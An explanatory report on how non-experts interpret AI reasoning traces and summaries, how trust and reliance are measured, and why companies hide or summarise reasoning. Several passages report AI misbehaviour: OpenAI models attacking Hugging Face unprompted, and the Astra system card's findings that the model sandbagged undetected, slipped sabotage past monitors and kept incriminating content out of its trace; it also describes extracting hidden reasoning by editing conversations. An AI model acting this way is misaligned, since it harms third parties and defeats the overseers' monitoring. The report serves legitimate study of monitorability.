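# How non-experts interpret displayed AI reasoning and how it affects their trust

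## What displayed reasoning is and how trust in it is measured

Displayed reasoning is text that an AI system shows its user about how it arrived at an answer. It became common after 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of a line of language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many readers cannot check this text. Researchers have therefore run experiments to test whether it leads people to accept more of the model's answers, and whether the additional answers they accept are correct.

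*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reprints examples of such text, which several AI models wrote about a question from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The question asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. Its four options include π²/4 − 2 (option A) and π²/4 + 2 (option B).

The model DeepSeek R1 first wrote out its working at length. It stated a trick for integrals of this form, wrote "But wait: Is that property always valid?", derived the trick again from scratch, integrated by parts and reached π²/4 − 2. The last lines were about how to format the letter A. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then cut this to a few sentences stating that the function is even, the trick applies and integration by parts gives the result. The answer, A, was correct.

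GPT-4o mini also wrongly described the whole integrand as symmetric, when only the x² cos x part is. DeepSeek R1 got this right. A reader who remembers calculus may well notice the error, but other readers will see a confident explanation with a correct answer under it.

### Three kinds of text

DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write intermediate text before its final answer. The unedited intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or raw chain of thought. According to OpenAI, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

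A reasoning summary is a shortened, rewritten version of the trace for users to read. The model that did the reasoning may not be the one that writes the summary. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a different model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning. Summaries can sound oddly personal. OpenAI's developer guide includes an example in which the model is asked for the capital of France. The reply is one short sentence, but the summary is nearly eighty words long, is written entirely in the first person, and mentions possibly adding a hint of Parisian charm to the reply.

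A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer exists. Palod and colleagues used a separate model, DeepSeek V3, to write theirs. They gave it the question and R1's answer and prompted it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. For the integral, it produced a proof that was neater than the trace but did not record how R1 had worked. A reader could easily mistake this proof for the reasoning behind the answer. Experiments usually compare texts like these with an answer-only condition, in which people see the answer and no reasoning.

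### What the trace is for

In 2022 researchers found that language models solved more logic and arithmetic problems when a prompt told them to think step by step. The usual explanation, which Anthropic gives, is that a model's earlier text becomes part of the input from which it produces the next word. A model that writes out its steps first can therefore draw on them, instead of having to get everything right in a single pass with no scratch work.

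Training then made the habit automatic. The large American companies keep their methods secret, so the best public account is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes the training of R1 and its forerunner, R1-Zero. R1-Zero made sixteen attempts at each question. A program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the working sat between the proper markers, giving the two equal weight. Nobody graded the content of the working. The model was then adjusted to make the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. As training went on, its working grew longer, and its score on a single attempt at AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

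The reasoning was also hard to read, with English and Chinese mixed in a single trace. DeepSeek began training R1 itself with thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding reasoning, and added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can read. When DeepSeek later trained R1 to be more helpful, it scored only the final reply, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

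DeepSeek rewarded right answers and separately made the text more pleasant to read, so the common remark that traces are not written for readers is not entirely accurate. But it gave no reward for telling readers what had produced the answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) describes a wider pattern in which developers introduced written-out reasoning to improve performance, and users now treat the same text as an explanation when judging whether to believe the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the stronger view that a trace is the model's working state stored in words and communicates nothing.

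Faithfulness is the degree to which the displayed reasoning reflects what caused the model's answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the question shapes the written reasoning, which in turn shapes the answer, and as unfaithful when the model gets from the question to the answer without relying on the written reasoning. Experiments have found many unfaithful cases. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine for its article *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that he doubts the usual training gives models an incentive to be faithful.

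Faithfulness is easy to confuse with correctness. A faithful trace can contain the mistake that led to a wrong answer, which would make it useful to a careful reader. An unfaithful trace can also accompany a correct answer. Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether a trace is faithful, but researchers can observe how readers respond to it.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's stated belief that a system or an answer is dependable. Reliance is what the person does with the answer, such as accepting it or changing their own answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, takes this distinction from older research on automation, where trust is an attitude and reliance is behavior.

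Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but not always. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but used AI more. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but used it anyway because "I can check it privately without anyone judging me". This student relied heavily on AI despite trusting it little, for a reason unrelated to the quality of its answers. The opposite also happens when someone who trusts a system overrules it on a question they know about.

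Researchers measure trust with questionnaires. After every problem, Palod and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with the statement "I trust the AI system's outputs" on a seven-point scale. They measured reliance by asking whether the AI's answer was correct, yes or no, with 25 cents at stake on each judgment. Without the money, a bored participant could accept all eight answers without checking them. Their main measure, "false trust", counts acceptances, so in these terms it measures reliance.

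Records of real conversations are a weaker source on both because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users typed next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions.

Neither kind of measure covers opinions about AI in general. A person may accept nine out of ten answers from a chatbot and still think the technology is dangerous. Evidence about trust in individual answers therefore cannot establish how displayed reasoning affects beliefs about AI risk.

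### Measuring acceptance

Most of the experiments show people a mix of right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept. The counts of right and wrong answers accepted give four measures.

- Acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown
- Acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown
- Discrimination = acceptance of right answers − acceptance of wrong answers
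- Share of accepted answers that are wrong = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Overreliance means accepting wrong answers. Palod and colleagues call accepting a right answer "correct judgment" and accepting a wrong one "misjudgment". They define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

One number is not enough to measure how displayed reasoning affects trust. In an invented example, a reader sees 100 answers, 50 of them right. Without displayed reasoning, she accepts 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. With it, she accepts 40 right answers and 30 wrong ones. She accepts 20 more answers overall but still judges 60 of the 100 correctly, the same as before.

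| | Answer-only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 50 | 30 (60%) | 40 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 50 | 20 (40%) | 30 (60%) |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 40% | 43% |
| Correct judgments, of 100 | 60 | 60 |

She now accepts 70 answers where she used to accept 50. A company could truthfully report that users find the product more convincing, or that they recognize more of its correct answers. But the gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is still 20 points, so the reasoning has made her more willing to accept answers without making her better at telling which ones are right.

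Raees and Papangelis object for this reason to the agreement rate, the percentage of AI answers that people accept. Eight of their 22 studies report it. In the example, the rate rises by 20 points, but it doesn't measure whether the reader should have agreed.

The bottom row of the table doesn't change because exactly half of the answers are right. In that case, the percentage of correct judgments equals 50 plus half the discrimination, here 50 + 10. With any other mix, it also depends on how many answers the reader accepts. Suppose that 90 of the 100 answers are right and the reader accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Without reasoning she accepts 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and with reasoning 72 and 6. Her correct judgments rise from 60 to 76 because she accepts more answers and most of them are right, but she is no better at telling right answers from wrong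 ones.

This is why Palod and colleagues fixed their AI's accuracy at 50%. If a model is nearly always right, a reader who accepts every answer appears to have good judgment. Fixing the accuracy makes the experiment less realistic, however. It can show whether a text helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a commercial product misleads its users, since that depends on how often the product errs. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is especially sensitive to the product's error rate. In the example with reasoning, this share falls from 43% to 8% when the model improves, even though the reader hasn't changed. A reader can also keep the share low by rejecting nearly every answer, but that makes the AI useless to them.

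None of these counts can distinguish people who relied on the AI for a right answer from people who had already worked it out themselves. In many experiments, people therefore answer first, then see the AI's answer and can revise their own. This gives two further measures, which Raees and Papangelis found in about half of the studies they reviewed. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong.

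Scoring appropriate reliance also requires a right answer, and open-ended writing may not have one. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes" (2026)*, a study of people who look for health information, measures users' confidence in deciding when to rely on a model, partly because appropriate reliance is hard to score in that field.

### Measuring confidence

Displayed reasoning may also change how people judge their own performance, which needs separate measures. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and an AI assistant to consult. After each problem, they rated on a slider how confident they were that their answer was right. At the end, they estimated how many of the ten they had answered correctly. Their overestimation is this estimate minus their true score.

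Calibration is the match between a person's confidence and how often that confidence proves right. The simplest measure of it is calibration bias:

calibration bias = mean confidence − accuracy

Confidence and accuracy both run from 0 to 1. A person who is 80% confident on every problem and solves six of ten has a bias of 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20, which indicates overconfidence. A negative bias indicates underconfidence.

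Zero bias sounds ideal but can hide a good deal. Take two more people who each solve six problems. One reports 60% confidence every time. The other reports 90% on the six that she gets right and 15% on the four that she gets wrong, which also averages 60%. Both have a bias of zero, yet only the second knows which of her answers to worry about. The Brier score separates them:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

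Here n is the number of problems, cᵢ is the confidence on problem i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is an average of squared errors, so lower is better. The person who always says 60% scores 0.24, the one who knows her weak spots scores 0.015, and the overconfident person who always says 80% scores 0.28. Anyone can score exactly 0.25 by answering 50% every time, so a score above that is worse than expressing no opinion either way.

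Fernandes and colleagues also use the word "discrimination", but they mean the difference between a person's mean confidence when right and when wrong. "Confidence gap" is a better term for this. A person can have a large confidence gap and still accept every answer the AI gives.

### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert here is someone who cannot check the answer independently, either by working it out or looking it up. Whether someone is a non-expert therefore depends on the question. A tax lawyer can judge an AI's answer about capital gains but may be unable to check the integral above, and most adults can check a sum in a shopping problem whatever their schooling.

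Palod and colleagues built their experiment around this definition. People who can solve a problem don't need the explanation, so its effect on them can't be measured, while people who know nothing of the subject find every explanation equally hard to follow. The team therefore recruited high-school graduates, who had studied basic physics, chemistry and mathematics but would struggle with the problems. Before each problem, participants reported whether they knew the answer immediately, thought they could reach it with more time, or could not solve the problem at all. Those who claimed to know the answer had to give it before seeing the AI's. The team acknowledges that a few participants may have known more than expected.

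Other studies define non-experts more loosely. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on lay users or paid online workers, often with tasks that had little to do with their knowledge or interests. But laypeople can still check some answers. LSAT-style problems take patience but no specialist knowledge, and some of the problems that Lim and colleagues used are school arithmetic, so participants in those studies could often have found a mistake by doing the work themselves. Their results apply most directly to readers who could check an answer but may not bother, and less directly to readers who have no way to check a medical or legal answer.

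## What AI companies show, summarize and hide

What readers can check also depends on how much of a model's reasoning the company shows. Of five leading developers, only DeepSeek currently shows the full reasoning traces of its main models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI show a summary or nothing, though Anthropic and Google used to show full traces.

### From the model to the screen

The model first writes a reasoning trace, which stays on the company's servers or leaves them only in encrypted form. A second program then rewrites the trace as a summary. According to an OpenAI representative in eWeek's *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, this step simplifies o3-mini's overcomplicated explanations, removes reasoning that OpenAI considers unsafe and translates the rest into the user's language. The app displays the summary, often in a collapsed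 panel that the user has to click to open.

Readers can't undo these changes. If a summary contains nothing disturbing, the trace may have been harmless, or the rewriting may have removed the disturbing part.

The rewriting can also add mistakes. According to a TechCrunch article, *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025), OpenAI's early summaries were "at times erroneous". When GPT-4o mini summarized R1's trace for the integral from the Indian entrance exam, it added an error about symmetry. Anyone who saw only the summary would have blamed R1. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's thinking, but customers cannot check this because no setting returns the original.

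Developers who build these models into their own products can tell how much the model wrote, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI charge them for the full reasoning, including the part that nobody outside the company can read. A developer might see a 200-token summary and a bill for 20,000 tokens. The bill doesn't show what the model wrote, and ordinary users of a chat app don't receive a bill like this.

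A summary can explain an answer well and still leave out what a reader would want to know about the model. *Reasoning*, the developer guide for xAI's Grok models (the guide now calls the company SpaceXSI), includes an example that asks how fast a projectile hits the ground when it is launched at 30 m/s from a 45-meter cliff. Grok's summary uses conservation of energy, arrives at about 42.4 m/s and explains why the launch angle doesn't matter. A physics student could check every line. But the summary shows no false starts, so the student can't tell whether Grok went straight to the energy method or first worked through several pages on the angle needlessly. That would be useful to know before trusting Grok with a harder problem.

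OpenAI's o3 model sometimes returned no reasoning summary, particularly when the developer had given it tools to use, according to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. A missing summary is therefore poor evidence that the model did not reason.

### Why OpenAI hid o1's trace

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, ChatGPT users saw a summary of its reasoning. Developers saw none of the reasoning, although they paid for every token of it. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), reprints the company's explanation for hiding the full reasoning. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning, and did not want users to see "an unaligned chain of thought", meaning one that might break OpenAI's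 rules on what a model should say.

Most of the explanation is about monitoring. OpenAI hoped to read traces for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user, but this only works if the model writes freely. If OpenAI trained the model to keep its trace polite and within the rules, the model might learn to leave a bad plan out of the trace while still carrying it out. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the trace to follow its policies or to please users. Because an untrained trace might contain things that the company would never allow in an answer, it kept the traces private.

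Willison objected that he could no longer see how a model had handled a complicated prompt, which he called "a big step backwards" for people who build software on these models. According to eWeek, OpenAI also threatened to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing its full reasoning.

The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train the trace, but it doesn't by itself justify hiding it, since a company could publish the trace unedited. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an analysis from June 2025, adds that OpenAI feared disclosure would push it to clean up the traces in training. If screenshots of ugly reasoning spread online, the easiest fix would be to teach the model not to write it.

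DeepSeek's efforts to make R1's reasoning more pleasant to read give this fear some support. Those efforts were much milder than teaching a model to conceal its plans, but the company did change the reasoning to suit an audience.

Summaries can avoid the problem because all the cleaning happens after the model has finished writing. Anthropic notes that the model that does the thinking never receives the summary. A company that already has a separate summarizer has less need to tidy the trace itself and could offer both texts, though users could still share screenshots of the raw trace.

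Monitoring has turned out to be useful. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened (Jeremy Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*). They could do this without ChatGPT's users having access to the traces, so the incident supports keeping traces readable and letting outside evaluators see them, but it doesn't settle what the public should see.

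OpenAI's other reasons are weaker grounds for hiding the trace from everyone. Few people want to read tens of thousands of tokens about an integral, but that is a reason to show a summary first and link to the full text. Unaligned text is a more serious worry because some of it could upset or endanger a user. But the public might learn the most about the model from the passages a company least wants to show, and readers of a cleaned summary can't know whether there were any. Competitive advantage is a separate reason, and the companies have since put a lot of work into protecting it.

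### DeepSeek's full display and OpenAI's response

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and showed users its entire reasoning trace. TechCrunch reported that many AI researchers preferred this approach, partly because the steps can help a user notice when the model's reasoning is going wrong. DeepSeek also invited developers to "view, display, and distill" the reasoning. Distilling means training another model on the output, so DeepSeek was letting rivals use R1's reasoning to train their own models.

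On February 6, 2025, OpenAI began to show longer summaries of o3-mini's reasoning. A representative told eWeek that the raw trace would stay hidden because "it's hard to understand", and that the new version was easy to read. eWeek pointed out that OpenAI had earlier mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for hiding the trace, and described the change as only a partial disclosure. Users could now read more text, but a second step had still simplified and filtered it, and they still couldn't compare it with the original.

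OpenAI does let people read the reasoning traces of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, as developers note in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. It could hardly hide them, because people who run a model on their own computers can record everything it generates.

R1's reasoning is shown without being summarized, so readers know that nobody removed a passage or introduced a mistake after the model finished. But they have far more to read, and they still don't know whether the text faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

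### How Anthropic and Google moved to summaries

Anthropic's approach was initially closer to DeepSeek's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide for developers who use Claude through Amazon. Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse".

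Since then, Anthropic has shown less and less. With models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the first few lines of a summary are more detailed than the rest, which developers found helpful for improving their prompts. Claude Mythos Preview dropped the detailed opening. On the current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, developers get an empty field unless they ask for a summary. Anthropic recommends leaving it empty in products that don't display reasoning, because the answer then starts appearing sooner. Asking Claude to write its internal reasoning into the answer may not get around the restriction, since several of the newer models may refuse.

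Google took Gemini's raw thoughts, the full text of its reasoning, away from people who were already using them. It first removed them from its developer service but left them in AI Studio, a website where developers try out prompts. In 2025 it replaced them with summaries there too. Developers protested in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes one developer who could no longer diagnose problems without the raw thoughts. They had been one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's main advantages over OpenAI's models.

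In the thread, Google staff conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, agreed that some uses require raw thoughts, according to TechIssuesToday. He explained that the summaries were an experiment, meant to help developers who use the service at scale see what the model was doing. These developers had received no reasoning since Google removed the raw thoughts, so the summaries were an improvement for them. Google also said in the thread that raw thoughts might one day become "a critical requirement of all AI systems".

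Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, nevertheless recommends reading the summaries to see how Gemini reached a bad answer. Google's staff had said the summaries were inadequate for this purpose, though Google also promised to improve them. Most of the people who complained were professionals who read traces to fix software. Experiments on error detection address the separate question of whether laypeople lose anything when a summary replaces the trace.

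xAI's practice has depended on the model and on who sells access to it. Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* describes Grok models that return no reasoning text. Oracle's *New Summarized Thinking Traces for xAI Grok Code Fast 1* announced summaries for a coding model. xAI's own service provides summaries for its current model, Grok 4.7.

### Practice in December 2026

An app built on these models can't show its users more reasoning than the AI company's service returns to the app's developer, so the developer guides describe the most those users could see. OpenAI's own app, ChatGPT, has shown summaries of its models' reasoning since o1. *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of Google's guide, is the source for the newest Google model in the table, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* is the source for the newest DeepSeek model.

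| Company and model | What consumers can see | What developers receive | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | A summary or nothing | A summary on request, in some cases after OpenAI has verified their organization | Monitoring, unaligned text, user experience and competition (2024); difficulty of reading the trace (2025) |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | A summary or nothing | A summary on request, plus an encrypted copy of the trace | Preventing misuse, including copying by rivals |
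| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | A summary or nothing | A summary, plus an encrypted record of the reasoning | Giving developers insight into the reasoning |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | A summary or nothing | A summary, plus an encrypted copy of the trace | None in its developer guide |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | The full trace, if the app displays it | The full trace | Letting users view, display and distill it (earlier guide) |

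An app's developer also decides whether to show users the reasoning text. Claude may skip thinking when a question is simple, or the developer may not have requested the summary, so a user who sees no reasoning can't tell whether the model did any.

### Copying by rivals

In distillation, a company sends a strong model many questions, collects the output and trains its own model to produce similar text. Final answers are useful for this, but a trace also contains the worked solution, including the methods the model tried and the checks it made. According to Kahn, the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of copying output this way, including the reasoning steps.

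Encryption alone did not stop the copying. A model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, so the developer's software sends the encrypted trace back with each new message, and the company's servers decrypt it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how copiers could get Claude to print the decrypted reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation before sending it back. Anthropic says such campaigns can use thousands of fake accounts.

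Anthropic now rejects a request if anything before the encrypted reasoning has changed, unless the developer agrees to continue without the reasoning. This rule applies to every developer account that uses Claude Fable 5.2, but on several slightly older models it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026. OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2. OpenAI also deletes stored reasoning when a conversation moves to a different organization or a less capable model, which it describes as a safeguard against distillation.

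Such measures inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation, and that some will have to change their software. A company would be unlikely to annoy paying customers over a danger it had made up. But Anthropic doesn't say how much better a copied model becomes when trained on traces rather than on answers alone, so outsiders can't judge how much hiding the traces protects its models.

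Anthropic also argues that a copied model can inherit Claude's abilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. This safety concern is legitimate, but Anthropic would have a commercial motive for hiding the traces even without it, and the public can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision. DeepSeek had less to lose by showing its traces in January 2025, when it was catching up with OpenAI and could win attention by being open.

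Of the reasons companies have given, concern about copying best explains why they hide the trace from everyone. If the concern were upsetting users, a company could let adults click through a warning, but it can't easily tell a curious reader from a rival with a fake account. Concern about copying also gives companies a reason to keep their summaries vague, because the same steps that would let a student verify a proof would help train a competing model.

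### Recurrent depth

These policies cover reasoning text that a model has written, but some models may write less of it. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model, and that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their "thinking" as a result. The technique is called recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is called a looped transformer.

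A language model is a stack of layers, each of which performs calculations on the output of the layer below. Normally the input passes through the stack once for each token the model writes. The model's depth is the number of calculations that must happen one after another before it writes something. Depth limits how many steps of a problem the model can work through without writing down intermediate results.

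A looped transformer runs the input through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an analysis from the week of the news, compares a model that runs 32 layers twice with one that runs 64 layers once. Both have the same depth, but the first needs half as many layers, so a company can get more out of a smaller and cheaper model. The loops pass along numbers instead of words, a form of reasoning researchers call "neuralese", so a company has no text from them to display or summarize.

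Some coverage made this sound more drastic than it was. Kahn wrote that a looped transformer's only natural-language output is its final answer. That would be true of a model that did all its reasoning in loops, but Astra still writes a trace, which OpenAI monitors. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, pointed out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the written reasoning. A model that does more computation before each token may need fewer written steps, but a bigger model may too.

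OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that this is reassuring because GPT-4, from 2023, could do so little in one step that its successors had to start writing notes. If Astra is at most twice as deep, it must still write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence.

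Doubling a model's depth may, however, more than double the length of the tasks it can complete without written steps. The analysis of Astra's architecture cites experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers was enough to double that length. At that rate, twice as many layers would make it about six times as long, because doubling the layers is equivalent to about 2.6 successive increases of 1.3 times, each of which doubles the length. According to the analysis, the 1.3 is uncertain, and running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones. Six times is therefore more of an upper guess than an estimate for Astra.

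Most critics were more worried about what comes next. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, wrote that Pachocki's statement was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now and could easily turn up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. The best evidence that the number of loops won't rise quickly is that larger looped models have so far used fewer of them. One research model with 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) averaged 32 loops, while the largest to date, with 20 billion, uses two. Nobody outside the companies knows whether this pattern holds for models of Astra's size.

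OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It also reported that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol overall.

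Recurrent depth may have little to do with this decline. Pachocki wrote that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that Astra's greater ability explains much, but not all, of the drop, and treats recurrence as one hypothesis for the rest. The decline also somewhat weakens OpenAI's 2024 argument that hiding the trace from users would help keep it faithful to the model's reasoning, because two years later the trace had become less informative anyway. It might have deteriorated faster if OpenAI had published it, but there is no way to check.

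A layperson who reads a short summary from such a model cannot tell whether the problem was easy, the summarizer cut a great deal, or the model did much of the work without writing it down. Even the full trace would not settle whether the model did unwritten work. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* therefore proposes a measure of how much unwritten step-by-step reasoning a model's design allows, as part of a call for companies to disclose such facts.

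There is already some agreement that companies should report on this. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 about forty researchers, including Pachocki, published a paper asking developers to test how well people can monitor their models' reasoning and to publish the results. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model by the time they release it. The report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test, so that someone outside the company can assess the work.

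## How readers reconstruct what the model did

DeepSeek shows its users the whole trace, but they still have to work out from it how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) found that readers mostly could not tell which lines influenced what the model wrote next. It is natural to read a trace like a colleague's notes and assume that each line follows from the important lines before it.

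### The deletion test

The team treated each sentence of a trace as one step. To find out whether a step depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier step, kept the rest of the text and had the model write the later step again. If the new sentence meant something different, the later step depended on the deleted one. In symbols, step sₜ depends on an earlier step sᵢ when

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without sᵢ)

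Here q is the question, M(…) is the sentence the model writes after the text in brackets, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". At least one other step must separate the two steps, because if the last sentence is removed, the model will write it again.

The team ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next word, so only the deletion could change the sentence. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences out of 10. The team kept only the clear cases, rated 2 or lower (a real change) or 8 or higher (no change), and found no mistakes when they checked 200 sentences by hand.

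The reasoning traces came from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3 working on 15 grade-school arithmetic problems. Eighty people answered 50 questions about them. Each question showed a trace up to a "target step", with four of the earlier steps marked A to D. Participants had to pick the one step whose deletion would change the target step. As a hint, they saw how the changed target step would begin. The top-scoring quarter of participants earned a £5 bonus.

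In one of the paper's examples, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Option A is a statement that James is doing sprints. Option B repeats the numbers in the problem, including the 60 meters. Option C is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Option D is a suggestion to understand the components first.

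The right answer is C, though B looks like the obvious choice because the target step repeats a number from it. Without B, the model still wrote that each sprint is 60 meters, probably because the question gives the distance. Without C, it began a different sentence, "So first, maybe I should find".

Participants chose the right step 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With 80 participants, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about two extra correct answers out of 50. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%.

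Neither education nor experience helped. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28%, and the others scored 30%. Those with a master's degree scored 29%, against 28% for those with a bachelor's. People who already knew about AI reasoning text scored 29%, and those who didn't scored 30%. Using AI tools more often made no difference, and neither did spending longer on a question. However, all participants had a degree and only 12 were new to reasoning text, so the comparisons cover a fairly narrow range of people.

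On half of the questions (25), at least 50% of participants picked the same option, so they were not choosing at random. That shared choice was right 40% of the time according to the results section and 42% according to the abstract. The 40% figure is probably correct, because it equals 10 of the 25 questions and no whole number of questions gives 42%.

Scores also depended heavily on which model had written the trace. People scored 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have had a consistent idea of how Qwen-3's text worked that led them to the wrong step.

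### Limits of the deletion test

The problems were easy enough that both models solved all of them, and the models may not have needed most of what they wrote. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps in reasoning models' traces had minimal effect on the answers to math questions. Removing half of the steps barely hurt the models' performance. On a harder problem, where the model needs its intermediate results, the influential steps might be the ones a reader would expect. Levy and colleagues expect their finding to hold in other subjects, but they did not test any. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, mapped the links between steps with a different method and found that the structure varies notably between models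 and between subjects.

A deletion can also change what the model writes next without changing how it solves the problem. Without "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", the model may have mentioned the 60 meters one sentence later and reached the same total. The test stopped after one sentence, so it doesn't show whether the model changed its method or only the order of its sentences. In another question, the model calculates that 16 discounted glasses cost $64, then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this doubt depended on the step that calculated the discount, but it actually depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight to stating the total. Losing this check matters more than a change in sentence order, but the model had already reached $64 in either case.

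Temperature 0 may exaggerate such effects, because when a model is almost equally likely to write either of two sentences, a trivial deletion can change which one it writes.

Readers can also misjudge which step mattered when a trace repeats a fact. In one trace, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and most participants picked the step that first stated this as the one that led to the multiplication by four. Their answer was scored as wrong because the trace repeated the fact just before the target step, so the fact was still available to the model after the first statement was deleted. These readers correctly saw that the fact mattered and missed only the repetition.

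A reasoning model often writes a deleted idea again later, so deleting it once underestimates its influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore keeps intervening until the idea is absent from the whole trace, then measures how far the model's distribution of final answers has shifted. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also ties importance to the final answer. It measures a step's "advantage", which is how much the step changes the model's chance of ending with a given answer. If a model would reach that answer 50% of the time before a step and 80% after it, the step has an advantage of 0.3. Most readers want to know why the model gave its answer, and this measure is closer to that question, so they might score better or worse on a test built around it.

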